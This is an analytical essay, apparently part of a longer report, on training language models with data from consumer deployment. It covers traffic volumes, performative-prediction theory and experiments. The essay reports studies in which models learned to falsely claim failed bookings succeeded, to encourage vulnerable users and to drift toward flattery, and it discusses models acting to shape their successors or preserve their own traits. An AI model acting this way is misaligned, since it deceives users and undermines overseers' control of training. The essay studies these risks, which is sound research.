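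The share of tokens eligible for training is probably falling. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT Enterprise customers generated about seven times as many output tokens in March 2026 as in June 2025. Among firms that had already adopted it by June, output grew nearly fourfold. Consumer use also grew, but the number of weekly users less than doubled over that period. If consumer and business use started out equal, then consumer use doubled and business use grew sevenfold, the consumer share would drop from 50% to 22%. If 20% of consumer use were opted out, the eligible share would drop from 40% to 18%, though the company would have twice as much eligible data.

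### Whether the data could run short

A small eligible share would limit the deployment loop only if it contained too few conversations to train on. The published experiments use very little data compared with consumer traffic. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, improved a small open model with about 14,000 real conversations.

ChatGPT users sent 2.6 billion consumer messages a day in June 2025, which would make about 260 million conversations a day if each had ten messages from the user. If 20% were opted out of training, about 210 million would be eligible, and OpenAI would collect 14,000 of them in about six seconds. If 99% were opted out, collecting 14,000 would take less than eight minutes. A company with a fiftieth of ChatGPT's traffic and 20% opted out would need about five minutes.

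Developers discard most of what they collect, and training a leading model probably takes far more than 14,000 examples. Suppose a company wanted ten million good conversations and kept only one in a thousand. ChatGPT's traffic would supply them in about seven weeks if 20% were opted out, but in just over a year if 90% were, which is a long time at the current pace of releases. A shortage of new chats could slow a very selective company if nearly everyone opted out, but it could still draw on chats it had stored earlier.

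Consumer chats could supply text on the scale of pre-training. If each message and its reply total 500 tokens, ChatGPT's eligible traffic in June 2025 came to about a trillion tokens a day. Ten days of that traffic would reach 10 trillion tokens, the start of the top range on the EU's form. But a developer would have good reasons not to use it all, since chats are repetitive and the older model wrote much of the text.

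Some kinds of conversation could still be scarce. A task found in one conversation in ten million would appear about 21 times a day among those 210 million, and perhaps never in a form that a developer could learn from. If businesses do some work that consumers rarely do, more consumer traffic will not make up for excluding business conversations.

### What people do on each side

People do a lot of work on consumer plans, outside business contracts. OpenAI estimated that in June 2025, 27% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans, or 716 million a day, related to work. The number of work messages had more than tripled in a year, but their share had fallen from 47% because personal use grew even faster.

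The remaining 73% also includes more than chat. For Signals, OpenAI uses a model to classify each message by whether it is likely to be part of someone's work or employment. A student's essay or a hobbyist's program would probably count as non-work, though either could be as demanding as an office task. Signals also excludes Codex, so it understates the technical work on the eligible side.

A larger share of Claude use is for work. The June 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports based on automatic classification of conversations, covers chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks (Anthropic, 2026). Personal use made up around 35% of those conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. About a third of conversations produced written work such as documents or presentations, and about a sixth produced code or other technical work. Explanations were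 the most common single output, at 17%.

The Index sorts use by product, which only roughly matches the line the terms draw between consumer and business use. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude.ai as capturing consumer use and its API as capturing mostly business use. Claude Code complicates this because it runs on both kinds of account. The technology news site The Decoder reported that in February 2026 coding was the top use, at 35%, and was shifting towards the API, where Claude Code made up a growing share. If some of those Claude Code sessions came from personal Pro and Max accounts, part of what looks like business coding in the Index could be used for training.

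*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) breaks down use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by account type. In the 28 days to 11 June 2026, Codex produced 63.3% of the combined output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT on business and enterprise plans, but 16.5% on individual plans. Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of organisational users.

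In these figures, agentic work is concentrated in business accounts, but consumers also do a great deal of it. If fewer than 1% of individual users produced 16.5% of the tokens through Codex, each generated on average at least 20 times as many tokens there as someone who didn't use Codex typically did in ChatGPT. Individual Codex users' tasks also got longer. The share who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

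Individual plans would produce as much Codex output as organisations if they generated 3.8 times as many tokens overall (63.3 ÷ 16.5). OpenAI does not publish the ratio, but 3.8 is plausible because individuals make up around 99% of ChatGPT's users. The comparison leaves out agents that companies build on the API, so it probably overstates the consumer share of all agentic work. Even so, it shows that OpenAI has more than idle conversation to train on.

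People also do much of the same work on both sides. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing, communication and summarising information were the most common uses of ChatGPT Enterprise, and people use consumer accounts for the same things. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reported in June 2026 that Codex accounted for 64% of enterprise customers' output tokens. Coding and operating systems or agents made up nearly three-quarters of agentic messages, while writing was still the most common use of ordinary ChatGPT. In the September 2025 edition of the Index, Anthropic found that use of both Claude.ai and the API was concentrated in coding, with relatively more coding and office administration on the API and more education and writing on Claude.ai.

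Business and consumer use differ more clearly in how much people take part. In that edition, 77% of business use on the API was automation, meaning that the user handed over the task, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. In the January 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), automation still dominated API use, while slightly more than half of Claude.ai conversations were collaborative. The next edition, which used February data, recorded a sharp fall in API automation, but the marketing news site PPC Land attributed this to a change in how workflows were classified. The 77% figure is therefore out of date, and it is hard to say how much the gap has actually narrowed.

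In the June 2026 edition, a typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and about two-thirds of the overall gap in autonomy came from people delegating more of the same tasks.

Each round of a conversation gives the user a chance to object, rephrase or approve, while an API pipeline may process millions of tokens without any such reaction. Consumer use may therefore supply a much larger share of these reactions than of tokens, perhaps close to its share of users. If a company trains on people's follow-ups, the business exclusion may remove a smaller share of the useful material than the token figures suggest. It probably removes a larger share for a company that wants examples of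 long, independent work.

Consumer use includes little automated work with no person in the conversation. PPC Land gives the example of API workflows that monitor market positions and propose investments. A company might also have a model sort every incoming invoice or check every insurance claim, with other software reading the answers. Such a system sends requests in a fixed format, often with private company data, and its mistakes may show up weeks later in a database that the AI company never sees. When a consumer uploads one invoice and asks about it, the conversation helps train the next model to read invoices, but does very little to train it to process 50,000 of them unattended.

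That gap has started to narrow. In December 2026, OpenAI extended "dots", its always-on agents, to the $20-a-month Plus plan. Dots watch a user's email and calendar and act without a prompt. OpenAI's default for individual accounts would presumably cover at least some of this activity, which would give it records of unattended work from consumers. But OpenAI would still learn little from them about running a company's systems, because they would come from managing one person's affairs.

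## What theory says when only part of the traffic returns

Companies collect plenty of consumer chats, but a loop that runs on only part of a company's traffic could be weaker than one that runs on all of it. The theory of performative prediction can be used to estimate how much weaker. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed it in *Performative Prediction* (2020) for models whose predictions change the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on loans that the previous one influenced.

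### When retraining settles down

Let θ stand for a model's weights and D(θ) for the data that people produce once that model is in use. A loss function measures how badly the model does on each example. Retraining chooses the weights with the lowest average loss on the current version's data, and a model is stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model back. Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities:

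- Sensitivity (ε) is how strongly the data reacts to the model. If two models' weights are a distance d apart, the data they lead to differs by at most εd. The measure of that difference is the earth mover's distance, the average distance one would have to move the examples to turn one set into the other.
- Smoothness (β) limits how much the training correction changes with the data. If an example shifts by a distance d, the correction it calls for changes by at most βd.
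- Strong convexity (γ) is the minimum curvature of the loss. If γ is positive, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a larger γ means steeper sides.

Suppose two versions differ by d. Their data differs by at most εd, so the average correction differs by at most βεd. In a bowl with curvature γ, a change of that size moves the lowest point by at most βεd/γ. If G(θ) is the model that comes from retraining on θ's data, then

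‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

When ε < γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, so each round of retraining brings the two versions closer together and both end up at the same stable model. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds remove 99.9% of the gap. When ε is at or above γ/β, retraining can fail to settle. In an extreme example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts ½ or more, and 1 otherwise. The retrained model's prediction then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

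A stable model is the best fit to data that it helped to produce, but it can still be a bad model. For example, an assistant could settle at a high level of flattery because its users reward flattery. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model is close to the best available one when feedback is weak, but "best" means lowest loss, and a low loss indicates a good model only if the loss function measures the right things.

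### When only a fraction comes back

Now suppose that deployment data has training weight α and that the rest of the training signal comes from a fixed source P, such as licensed books. The next version learns from the mixture

(1 − α)P + αD(θ)

Replacing θ with θ′ leaves the P part of the mixture unchanged and can affect only the fraction α that comes from deployment, so the two mixtures differ by at most αε‖θ − θ′‖. The effective sensitivity is αε, and retraining settles if αε < γ/β. A loop with εβ/γ = 3 might never settle if the company trained only on deployment data, but it would settle for any α below one third.

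By this measure, the loop's strength is proportional to α, so the loop disappears only when α = 0. If a company cuts α from 0.4 to 0.1, each version becomes a quarter as sensitive to the previous one as before.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, prove a more general version, in which the outside data can change too. (Their α is the weight of the outside data, so it corresponds to 1 − α here.) If the outside data keeps changing, retraining has no fixed model to converge to. They simulated this with credit records for 30,000 people, with some applicants adjusting their details to suit the lender's model. Giving the outside group more weight helped retraining stay close to the stable model when that group stayed the same, but made things worse when the group changed at random each round. The outside data for a language model also changes, since part of it is web text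 that earlier models wrote or influenced.

The derivation also holds ε constant, but excluding business use changes whose reactions count. If consumers adapt to a model more readily than an invoice-processing system does, a consumer-only dataset has a higher ε than a mixed one. Excluding business use could then lower α and raise ε at the same time.

### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

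Of the theory's assumptions, strong convexity most clearly fails for neural networks. A strongly convex loss has a single lowest point, but a network's loss cannot, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights without changing the network's behaviour. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) shows that repeated gradient descent needs a strongly convex loss to guarantee convergence, however weak the feedback is. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows convergence for losses that are not convex in the weights, but only under different assumptions about how the model affects the data.

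The assumption that feedback is weak and smooth is also doubtful. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call such restrictions "patently false in practice". Their main example is a doctor who treats every patient whose predicted risk is above a cut-off, so a tiny change in the prediction can change whether a patient is treated. Similarly, if a company releases whichever candidate language model gets better ratings, a tiny difference in ratings can decide which model hundreds of millions of people use.

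Farina and Perdomo have a method that works however strongly people react, but it produces a random mixture of models instead of a single one. The number of deployments it needs also grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. A language model can have billions of parameters, so the method is impractical here.

It is more useful to follow a model's predictions than its weights. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers a language model trained on a mixture of fresh real text and text from its predecessor. If each version learns its training distribution perfectly, any departure from the real text shrinks each round by a factor equal to the predecessor's share of the mixture, whatever the shape of the loss in weight space. Perfect learning is a strong assumption of its own, but *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves that retraining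 is also stable for imperfect models if the first model is good enough and each round keeps a high enough proportion of the original data.

These results don't guarantee that a commercial language model will stabilize. The inequality ε < γ/β can't be checked for such a model, because γ has no useful value. The more robust result is that outside data pulls each new version back towards that data, and that the pull weakens as α rises.

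### A worked example

Let x be the share of a model's answers that open by praising the user's question. Such openings make up a share b of the other training data. Users like them and keep more of those answers, so the share in the selected deployment data is higher than in the model's own output by an amount g. If the new version matches its training mixture, then

x(next) = (1 − α)b + α(x + g)

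Setting x(next) equal to x gives the level at which the trait settles:

x = b + αg/(1 − α)

If b = g = 0.10, α = 0.5 and x starts at 0.10, the next three versions have levels of 0.150, 0.175 and 0.1875, approaching 0.200. If a bug then raises the level for a single round, a fraction α of the increase remains in the next version, α² in the one after, and so on.

| Training weight (α) | Level at which the trait settles | Share of a one-off disturbance left after three versions |
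|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.1% |

The long-run shift falls proportionally faster than α. Cutting α to a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.1, cuts the shift to about a ninth, from 0.100 to 0.011. At α = 1, there is no outside data to counter the trait, so the share of answers with it rises by 0.10 with every version until nearly all have it.

The example assumes that the company trains on the old model's answers, or on rewards based on them. If it uses only users' prompts, little of x comes back, and the carry-over is much smaller than α.

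It also assumes that the company throws away old data after each round. Hardt works out what happens if the company keeps everything. Suppose each round adds as much data as the original pool held, and half of the added data is fresh real data. After ten rounds, about a third of the first model's departure from the real data remains, compared with 0.1% if the company had trained only on the latest mixture. Keeping chats for longer could therefore make a model's old habits fade much more slowly, even if it didn't make new ones stronger.

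### How users' choices change the sum

A constant g is a simplification, because users can select for a trait only when the answers they see differ in it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) model this choice directly in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. A user sees K outputs from the same model, such as four pictures from an image generator, and tends to pick the one with the highest reward (a number for how much the user likes it). The next model trains on the chosen outputs, with or without other data.

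With no other data, the average reward rises each round in proportion to how much the reward varies across outputs, until that variation disappears. Mixing in a fixed source of data limits the change. The average reward still ends up higher than in the fixed source, but the model stays within a bounded distance of that source if α is below 1/K, where K is the number of outputs users choose from. This threshold is one half for two outputs and one quarter for four.

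Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as planes and cats. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier was most confident about. After training only on the kept images, the model produced some classes much more often than others, although the selection didn't target any class. When the kept images made up a third of the training mixture, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the classifier's confidence still rose.

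In the praise example, suppose users choose between two answers and prefer the one with praise 80% of the time when only one has it. Under the same rule, with b = 0.10, the trait settles at 0.194 for α = 0.5, 0.115 for α = 0.2 and 0.106 for α = 0.1, slightly below the levels in the table.

If only one in a thousand of the outside examples has a trait, the trait settles at about 0.25% when α = 0.5, but at about 58% when α = 0.8. Above α = 0.625, a rare trait gains more from users' choices each round than it loses to the outside data. A company is unlikely to give deployment data that much weight across a whole training run, though it could come closer in post-training.

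### Why excluding business use need not lower α

α depends on how many examples the developer includes and how heavily it weights each one, so a small eligible share doesn't imply a small α. If 40% of a company's traffic is eligible, α could be 2% or 30%.

Suppose a developer wants 20 million good conversations in a training set of 100 million examples, so that α is 0.2 if all examples count equally. All of its traffic would yield 200 million good conversations, and its consumer traffic alone would yield 60 million. Excluding business use removes 70% of the pool but does not change α, because consumer traffic still yields more than the 20 million needed.

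The outcome changes if suitable records are scarce. Suppose the developer wants records of long, independent work and can find only 8 million, of which 2 million come from consumers. Excluding business use then lowers α for this kind of data from 0.08 to 0.02. The developer could restore α to 0.08 by using each remaining record four times, or by giving each one four times the weight, but the model would then learn more of the quirks of those 2 million records.

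These errors also carry over to later versions. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in each new version into a part from its own limited sample and a part inherited from earlier versions. The paper's experiments included a system that learns which language model to send a question to. Uncertainty estimates that ignored the inherited part were often too narrow, even after many rounds of retraining. In the praise example, if each version adds an independent random error of the same typical size, the accumulated error is about 15% larger than a single version's at α = 0.5 and 0.5% larger at α = 0.1. A developer that gives a small pool more weight therefore makes each version's error larger and also preserves the carry-over.

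Curation, the work of choosing, checking and preparing examples, often limits how many conversations a company can train on. If its reviewers can check 100,000 conversations a month, they will check that many whether the pool contains ten million or a billion. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, because the model must write and score many attempts at each prompt, and the company runs out of computing power long before it runs out of prompts. In these cases, excluding business use changes which conversations the company selects, but hardly changes how many.

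The largest companies have so much consumer traffic that curation is probably a tighter limit than supply for ordinary chat. Supply is probably the tighter limit for unattended work inside businesses. If so, excluding enterprise traffic would weaken the loop for automated business tasks but do little to weaken it for tone, helpfulness and everyday writing.

Excluding business data could even strengthen some kinds of drift. Suppose consumers push praise up by g = 0.10, business users don't push it, and each group would supply half of the deployment data. Training on both groups gives an average push of 0.05, and at α = 0.2 the trait settles at 0.1125. If the company drops the business half and keeps α at 0.2, the push is 0.10 and the trait settles at 0.125. Business customers who use the same model would then get more praise than if the company had trained on their chats too.

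### When training rewards influence on a successor

Drift can occur without an incentive, as in the worked example, where no version gains anything from what the next one learns. For training to favour conduct because of its effect on a successor, a further condition must hold.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some conduct would improve a learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would learn that conduct more often than by chance. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. For example, the news recommender's incentive to make its audience easier to predict is not revealed if its training never connects a recommendation with who comes back later.

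Another of their tests shows that a change in training can reveal an incentive while the score stays the same. A learner predicts two random quantities that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round. Learners almost never found this trick under plain training, but they often did when trained with the same outer loop as in their game, especially with large populations and frequent copying.

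In a simulated news recommender, learners with more than 60% accuracy changed their audience more under the outer loop than under plain training, while less accurate learners changed it less. A test on a weak model could therefore miss an incentive that a stronger model would exploit.

They also traced two ways this can happen. An outer loop may reward results over a longer period, so an agent gains by giving up some reward now for more later. The training may instead pick up a correlation. An agent that cooperates now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards, even if the algorithm gives no value to the future. Something similar could happen across model versions. If users get used to praise from version n, they may rate version n+1 higher for praising them, and a developer would see only that praise goes with good ratings.

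A real incentive across versions depends on three conditions. First, a model's conduct in today's chats must change the data that later versions learn from, which requires α above zero. Second, that change must help a later version do well on whatever the company measures. Third, and hardest to meet, the credit must go to the weights, or the line of models, that caused the change. Suppose a company trains several candidates on the same pool of logs and picks the best. Any benefit from the old version's influence on users goes to all the candidates, so the comparison doesn't favour those that resemble the old version. Krueger and colleagues' rotation of learners worked in their small tests for the same reason.

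The credit could return if a company kept updating one set of weights on its own users' reactions. It could also return if the company ran several lines of models in parallel, each learning from its own users, and kept the most successful. Either way, selection would need enough rounds to work. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year, far fewer than the thousands of steps in a simulation. Continuous online training would remove that limit.

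Unlike drift, an incentive for conduct that requires a sacrifice now can disappear entirely when α falls below a threshold. In Krueger and colleagues' game of repeated choices, cooperating loses a player half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. If only a fraction α of that later point came back, cooperating would raise the player's total score only if α were above one half. Any positive α would be enough to create an incentive for conduct that requires no sacrifice now, such as flattery that users already reward.

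### Which motives training might produce

A model could also care about its successors for reasons that training never rewarded. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts possible motives partly by how far into the future they extend. A reward-seeker wants a high score on the current episode. A deployment-influence seeker wants to be the model that is deployed, and would give up reward to stay in use. A schemer, the kind of model most of Carlsmith's report is about, wants influence to serve some longer-term goal.

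A pure reward-seeker has no reason to shape a successor unless its own reward depends on what the successor does. A deployment-influence seeker might prefer to have no successor, though it could try to make its own traits survive in one. A schemer has the clearest reason to use an open loop, if it expects the next version to share its goal. Redwood Research also warns that a mostly short-sighted model with a slight wish for long-term power might try to influence later models whenever it would lose little reward by doing so. Flattering users or slipping a preference into ordinary answers could be ways to do this without losing much reward.

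There is some evidence that models have the least far-sighted of these motives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) finds reward-seeking in leading models and an upward trend during a commercial reinforcement learning run. Seeking reward is much less far-sighted than wanting to shape a successor, but stored chats could narrow that gap. In an essay, Redwood Research asks whether reward-seekers might respond to distant incentives, such as someone rewarding an action long after it happened. A company that keeps chats for years can give such delayed rewards. A model that took this possibility seriously might treat any consumer chat as part of a future training run.

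A model's idea of itself could matter too. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) tests five models in scenarios where they decide whether to train a successor as a continuation of themselves, as a subordinate, or as a system that follows the operator. The test's premise is that a successor with the same goals might count as another self, which would give the model a reason to reproduce itself whatever its instructions were. A model that helps to prepare training data would have a much more direct way to do this than one that can only talk to users.

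### Whether the conduct would stay with consumers

Suppose training on consumer chats rewarded a model for shaping its successors, and the company served the same model to businesses. The behavior would be rewarded only in consumer chats, since business chats don't return to training. A model that could tell the two apart might therefore behave this way only with consumers. It would often have clues, such as the operator's instructions or the fixed format of an automated request. The subject of a chat would be a poor guide, because people do so much work on personal accounts.

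However, training does little to make a model treat business chats differently from consumer chats. If business chats never enter training, nothing penalises the model for behaving in them as it does with consumers. A company could add a penalty through simulated business tasks, but only for conduct that its tests detect. A habit learned from consumer chats would probably spread to business chats by default, much as references to goblins in OpenAI's models spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

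Deliberate conduct is harder to predict. Redwood Research distinguishes models that always act as if they were in training from models that stop doing so when they think they are not. The first kind would treat business customers and consumers alike. In business chats, the second kind might stop trying to influence later models, but its other motives would then affect its behavior more. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that a goal that arises in one running copy of a model could spread to others through persistent memory, shared context or online learning. If a business gives its agents a shared memory, such a goal could spread between them even if none of the business's chats were used for training.

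## Experiments on training with data from deployment

Researchers have tested parts of the deployment loop on language models, mostly small ones, and usually with software in place of users. The results support the idea that outside data weakens the loop for broad traits such as political leaning. They are much less reassuring about behavior that appears only with certain users or after certain words.

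### Retraining on the answers that worked

Corrêa and colleagues ran a loop of this kind for five generations with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on three types of planning puzzle. In Blocksworld, the model must restack blocks into a given arrangement. In Rovers, it directs robots on Mars, and in Sokoban, it pushes boxes around a grid where one wrong push can trap them permanently. Each generation attempted 1,000 tasks of each type. A program checked the plans, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the correct ones, including those from earlier generations. If a task had several correct plans, they kept the shortest.

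By the fifth generation, the model solved about three times as many tasks as the original in Blocksworld and Sokoban, and five times as many in Rovers. Most of the improvement came in the first three generations. Later models also found longer plans, of up to 35 steps in Blocksworld, where the original rarely got past 20. The researchers tested each generation on the same tasks it had practised on, so these results don't measure how well it would do on new ones.

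Most of the gain came from selecting successful attempts. The original model solved 52 Blocksworld tasks, and five generations of training on successes raised that to 154. When the researchers trained on every attempt, including failures, the model peaked at 84 and ended at 79. The fifth generation had 4,017 training examples in that run, compared with 356 in the run with selection. If success is easy to check, a company can get more from a small, well-chosen part of its logs than from all of them, and going without business customers' logs may make little difference.

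As explained earlier, keeping only the successes amounts to reinforcement learning with an unstated reward. If N₊ of N attempts succeed, a step of the REINFORCE algorithm differs from a fine-tuning step only in length:

REINFORCE step = (N₊/N) × fine-tuning step on the successes

With 52 successes in 1,000 attempts, the REINFORCE step is about a twentieth as long as the step from fine-tuning on the successes alone. When the training data includes successes from earlier generations, an answer gets more weight if older versions of the model gave it more often than the current one does. A company that keeps chats for years and trains on them would therefore reward some of its older models' habits, as long as users had approved of them.

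In the planning experiment, the unstated reward was harmless because the program could reliably tell valid plans from invalid ones. Users may not judge a model's outputs as reliably. The puzzles also could not test the warning by Corrêa and colleagues that users' choices might work against safety training.

### When users' approval is the reward

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the loop from deployment to training with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training that behaved well in nearly all of their scenarios. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the assistant on these ratings with KTO, a method that makes approved responses more likely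 and disapproved ones less likely. They then collected new conversations with the updated assistant and repeated the process.

Within a few rounds, the assistant had learned to act harmfully to get approval. In one scenario, its booking tool failed with an error the user could not see, and it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, it acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs or violence, and learned to encourage those who wanted encouragement.

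At first, every simulated user rewarded this behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy scenario more realistic by having only 2% of users reward it, while the rest preferred sound advice. The assistant learned to encourage the 2% and kept giving good advice to everyone else. It could recognise the 2% from background information implying they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, but the effect did not depend on that particular cue.

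This result exposes a gap in the worked example about praise, which assumes that the model treats all users alike. Under that assumption, if only 2% of users pushed for praise, the average push would fall from 0.10 to 0.002, and at α = 0.2 the trait would settle at 0.1005, almost exactly where it started. But a model that can tell users apart can behave differently with each group, so a small group can have a large effect on how the model treats that group. Similarly, a model told that only some users' chats are used for training can behave differently towards those users.

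Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix standard safety data into each round of training. Even when this data made up to 75% of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy scenario, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. This was probably because few of the safety examples resembled the situations in which harmful behavior was rewarded. The second safeguard was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the booking assistant switched from lying to talking users out of their trips, which is harder to spot. Public tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models, and none at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

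The researchers chose scenarios in which they expected trouble, and the vulnerable users were close to caricatures. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary training methods can teach a model to find and exploit a vulnerable minority, but it gives little indication of how often this would happen with real users. Harmful behavior also emerged when they trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

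*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that training on preferences increases sycophancy, the milder version of the problem, when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's highest-scoring answers. A developer could check for this before training by sampling many answers to the same prompts and seeing whether the top-rated ones agree with the user's mistakes more often than the rest.

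Training on written feedback can also make a model less safe, even when the feedback is friendly. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) used the same basic technique as Kleine Buening and colleagues, which trains a model to answer as it would have if it had seen the user's follow-up. They gave Qwen3 14B 20 harmful requests, all of which it initially handled safely. The simulated users were instructed to accept refusals and typically praised them. After repeated rounds, the model complied with 55% of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety test, up from 31% at the start. In a variant where the model saw the feedback before writing its training answers, compliance reached 64%. A fixed cue that read only "Excellent" raised it to 97%.

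Nobody in these experiments asked the model to comply, and every reply it began with was safe. Randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause the problem, but harmless prompts that the researchers had searched for did. Adding random harmless prompts to the harmful ones did not prevent it. The published figures come from the point in training where the safety scores were worst, so a typical run would look milder. Microsoft's filter for safety-sensitive content, applied to the logs behind its coding model, would presumably remove most prompts like the original 20, but it might well miss the harmless-looking ones.

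### What real conversations add

Researchers can study real users through two public collections of chats. WildChat contains over a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who received free access in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people compare models. Both resemble consumer use more than business use, although WildChat includes only people who agreed to share their chats, and the users in LMSYS-Chat-1M were often testing the models.

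In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. In about 27% of messages, users retried a request and added feedback, such as a correction or a new detail. This share rose to 83% after the fifth turn. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise, so a company that trained only on praise would ignore nearly all the feedback users give.

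The researchers, most of them at Meta, used these messages to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They kept the users' words but had Llama write new replies, to avoid training on ChatGPT's. In one method, they had the model rewrite an unsatisfactory reply using the user's follow-up, then trained it to prefer the rewrite. In the other, the model wrote 64 replies to a prompt, and a reward model ranked them using a summary of that user's past preferences.

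Both methods improved Llama's answers. An AI judge preferred the original Llama's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time, and this rose to as much as 54.9% after training. In a study with ten participants, people preferred the trained models to the original Llama about 73% of the time. Training on the rewrites improved the score by 23.4 points with filtering but only 2.5 without it. The filter discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original reply, so users influenced the result mainly where the reward model's scores matched their preferences.

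Two results in the same paper help separate the value of users' prompts from the value of their preferences. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of instruction-following, the model that learned from users' preferences won 77.9% of comparisons, while a model trained on the same prompts with a general-purpose reward model won 77.0%. Users' preferences made more difference to how well answers suited a particular person. For general ability, then, a company may get most of the benefit from prompts alone, which are the part of the log through which the old model influences the new one least.

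Jin and colleagues also found that data from 1,268 users was more useful than the same amount from ten users. Consumer traffic comes from a wide variety of users.

Liu and colleagues had less success with the same kind of material. They first asked GPT-4o-mini to find the messages that contained feedback. In fully labelled conversations, it found about 36% of these messages, and about 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. Praise could also be misleading. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users thanked the model for answering requests it should have refused.

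Training on whether users sounded pleased gave mixed results. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, initially scored 26.0 on WildBench, the benchmark of longer and more complex questions. Its score fell to 21.3 after it was trained to favour responses that users had praised in the LMSYS chats and avoid those they had complained about. Training on new answers from a stronger model raised the score to 28.9, but the score was 24.5 when the stronger model had seen the user's complaint before answering. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess users' unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

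Jin and colleagues also found only small gains before filtering. Users' raw reactions appear to improve a model little unless a company processes them heavily. That processing takes money and computing power, which again suggests that curation limits the use of consumer chats more than the supply of chats does.

### Shares and absolute numbers

In the partial-loop formula, the strength of feedback depends on its share of the training data. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this directly in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*. They trained two copies of a model on simulated feedback derived from American opinion surveys, one with an audience of 90% Democrats and the other with an audience of 90% Republicans. They then asked both copies questions that neither had seen in training and counted how often the answers differed.

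In their main experiment, the copies differed on 41% of questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. In a further test with the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the researchers gradually replaced each copy's own feedback with feedback from the whole population:

| Feedback from the copy's own audience | Questions on which the copies differed | If the effect were exactly proportional |
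|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| 75% | 21.3% | 24.9% |
| 50% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| 25% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| 0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The last column gives the values on a straight line between the two ends, and the measured values lie close to them. Each measured value comes from a single run of one very small model, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the pattern is roughly what the formula predicts for a broad trait. More feedback also widened the difference between the copies, from 20.6% to 32.9% when the number of simulated users rating each question rose from 10 to 50 and the audience stayed the same.

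Keeping original data also matters when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. Without selection, this can cause model collapse, in which outputs become less varied and rare ones disappear. Corrêa and colleagues extended their planning experiment to ten generations and saw no sign of collapse. But they had kept valid plans from every earlier generation, partly to prevent it, so selection may not fully explain the result. The image experiment by Ferbach and colleagues, described earlier, separates the effects of selection and retained data more clearly, because selection alone did not keep the classes balanced but adding original images did.

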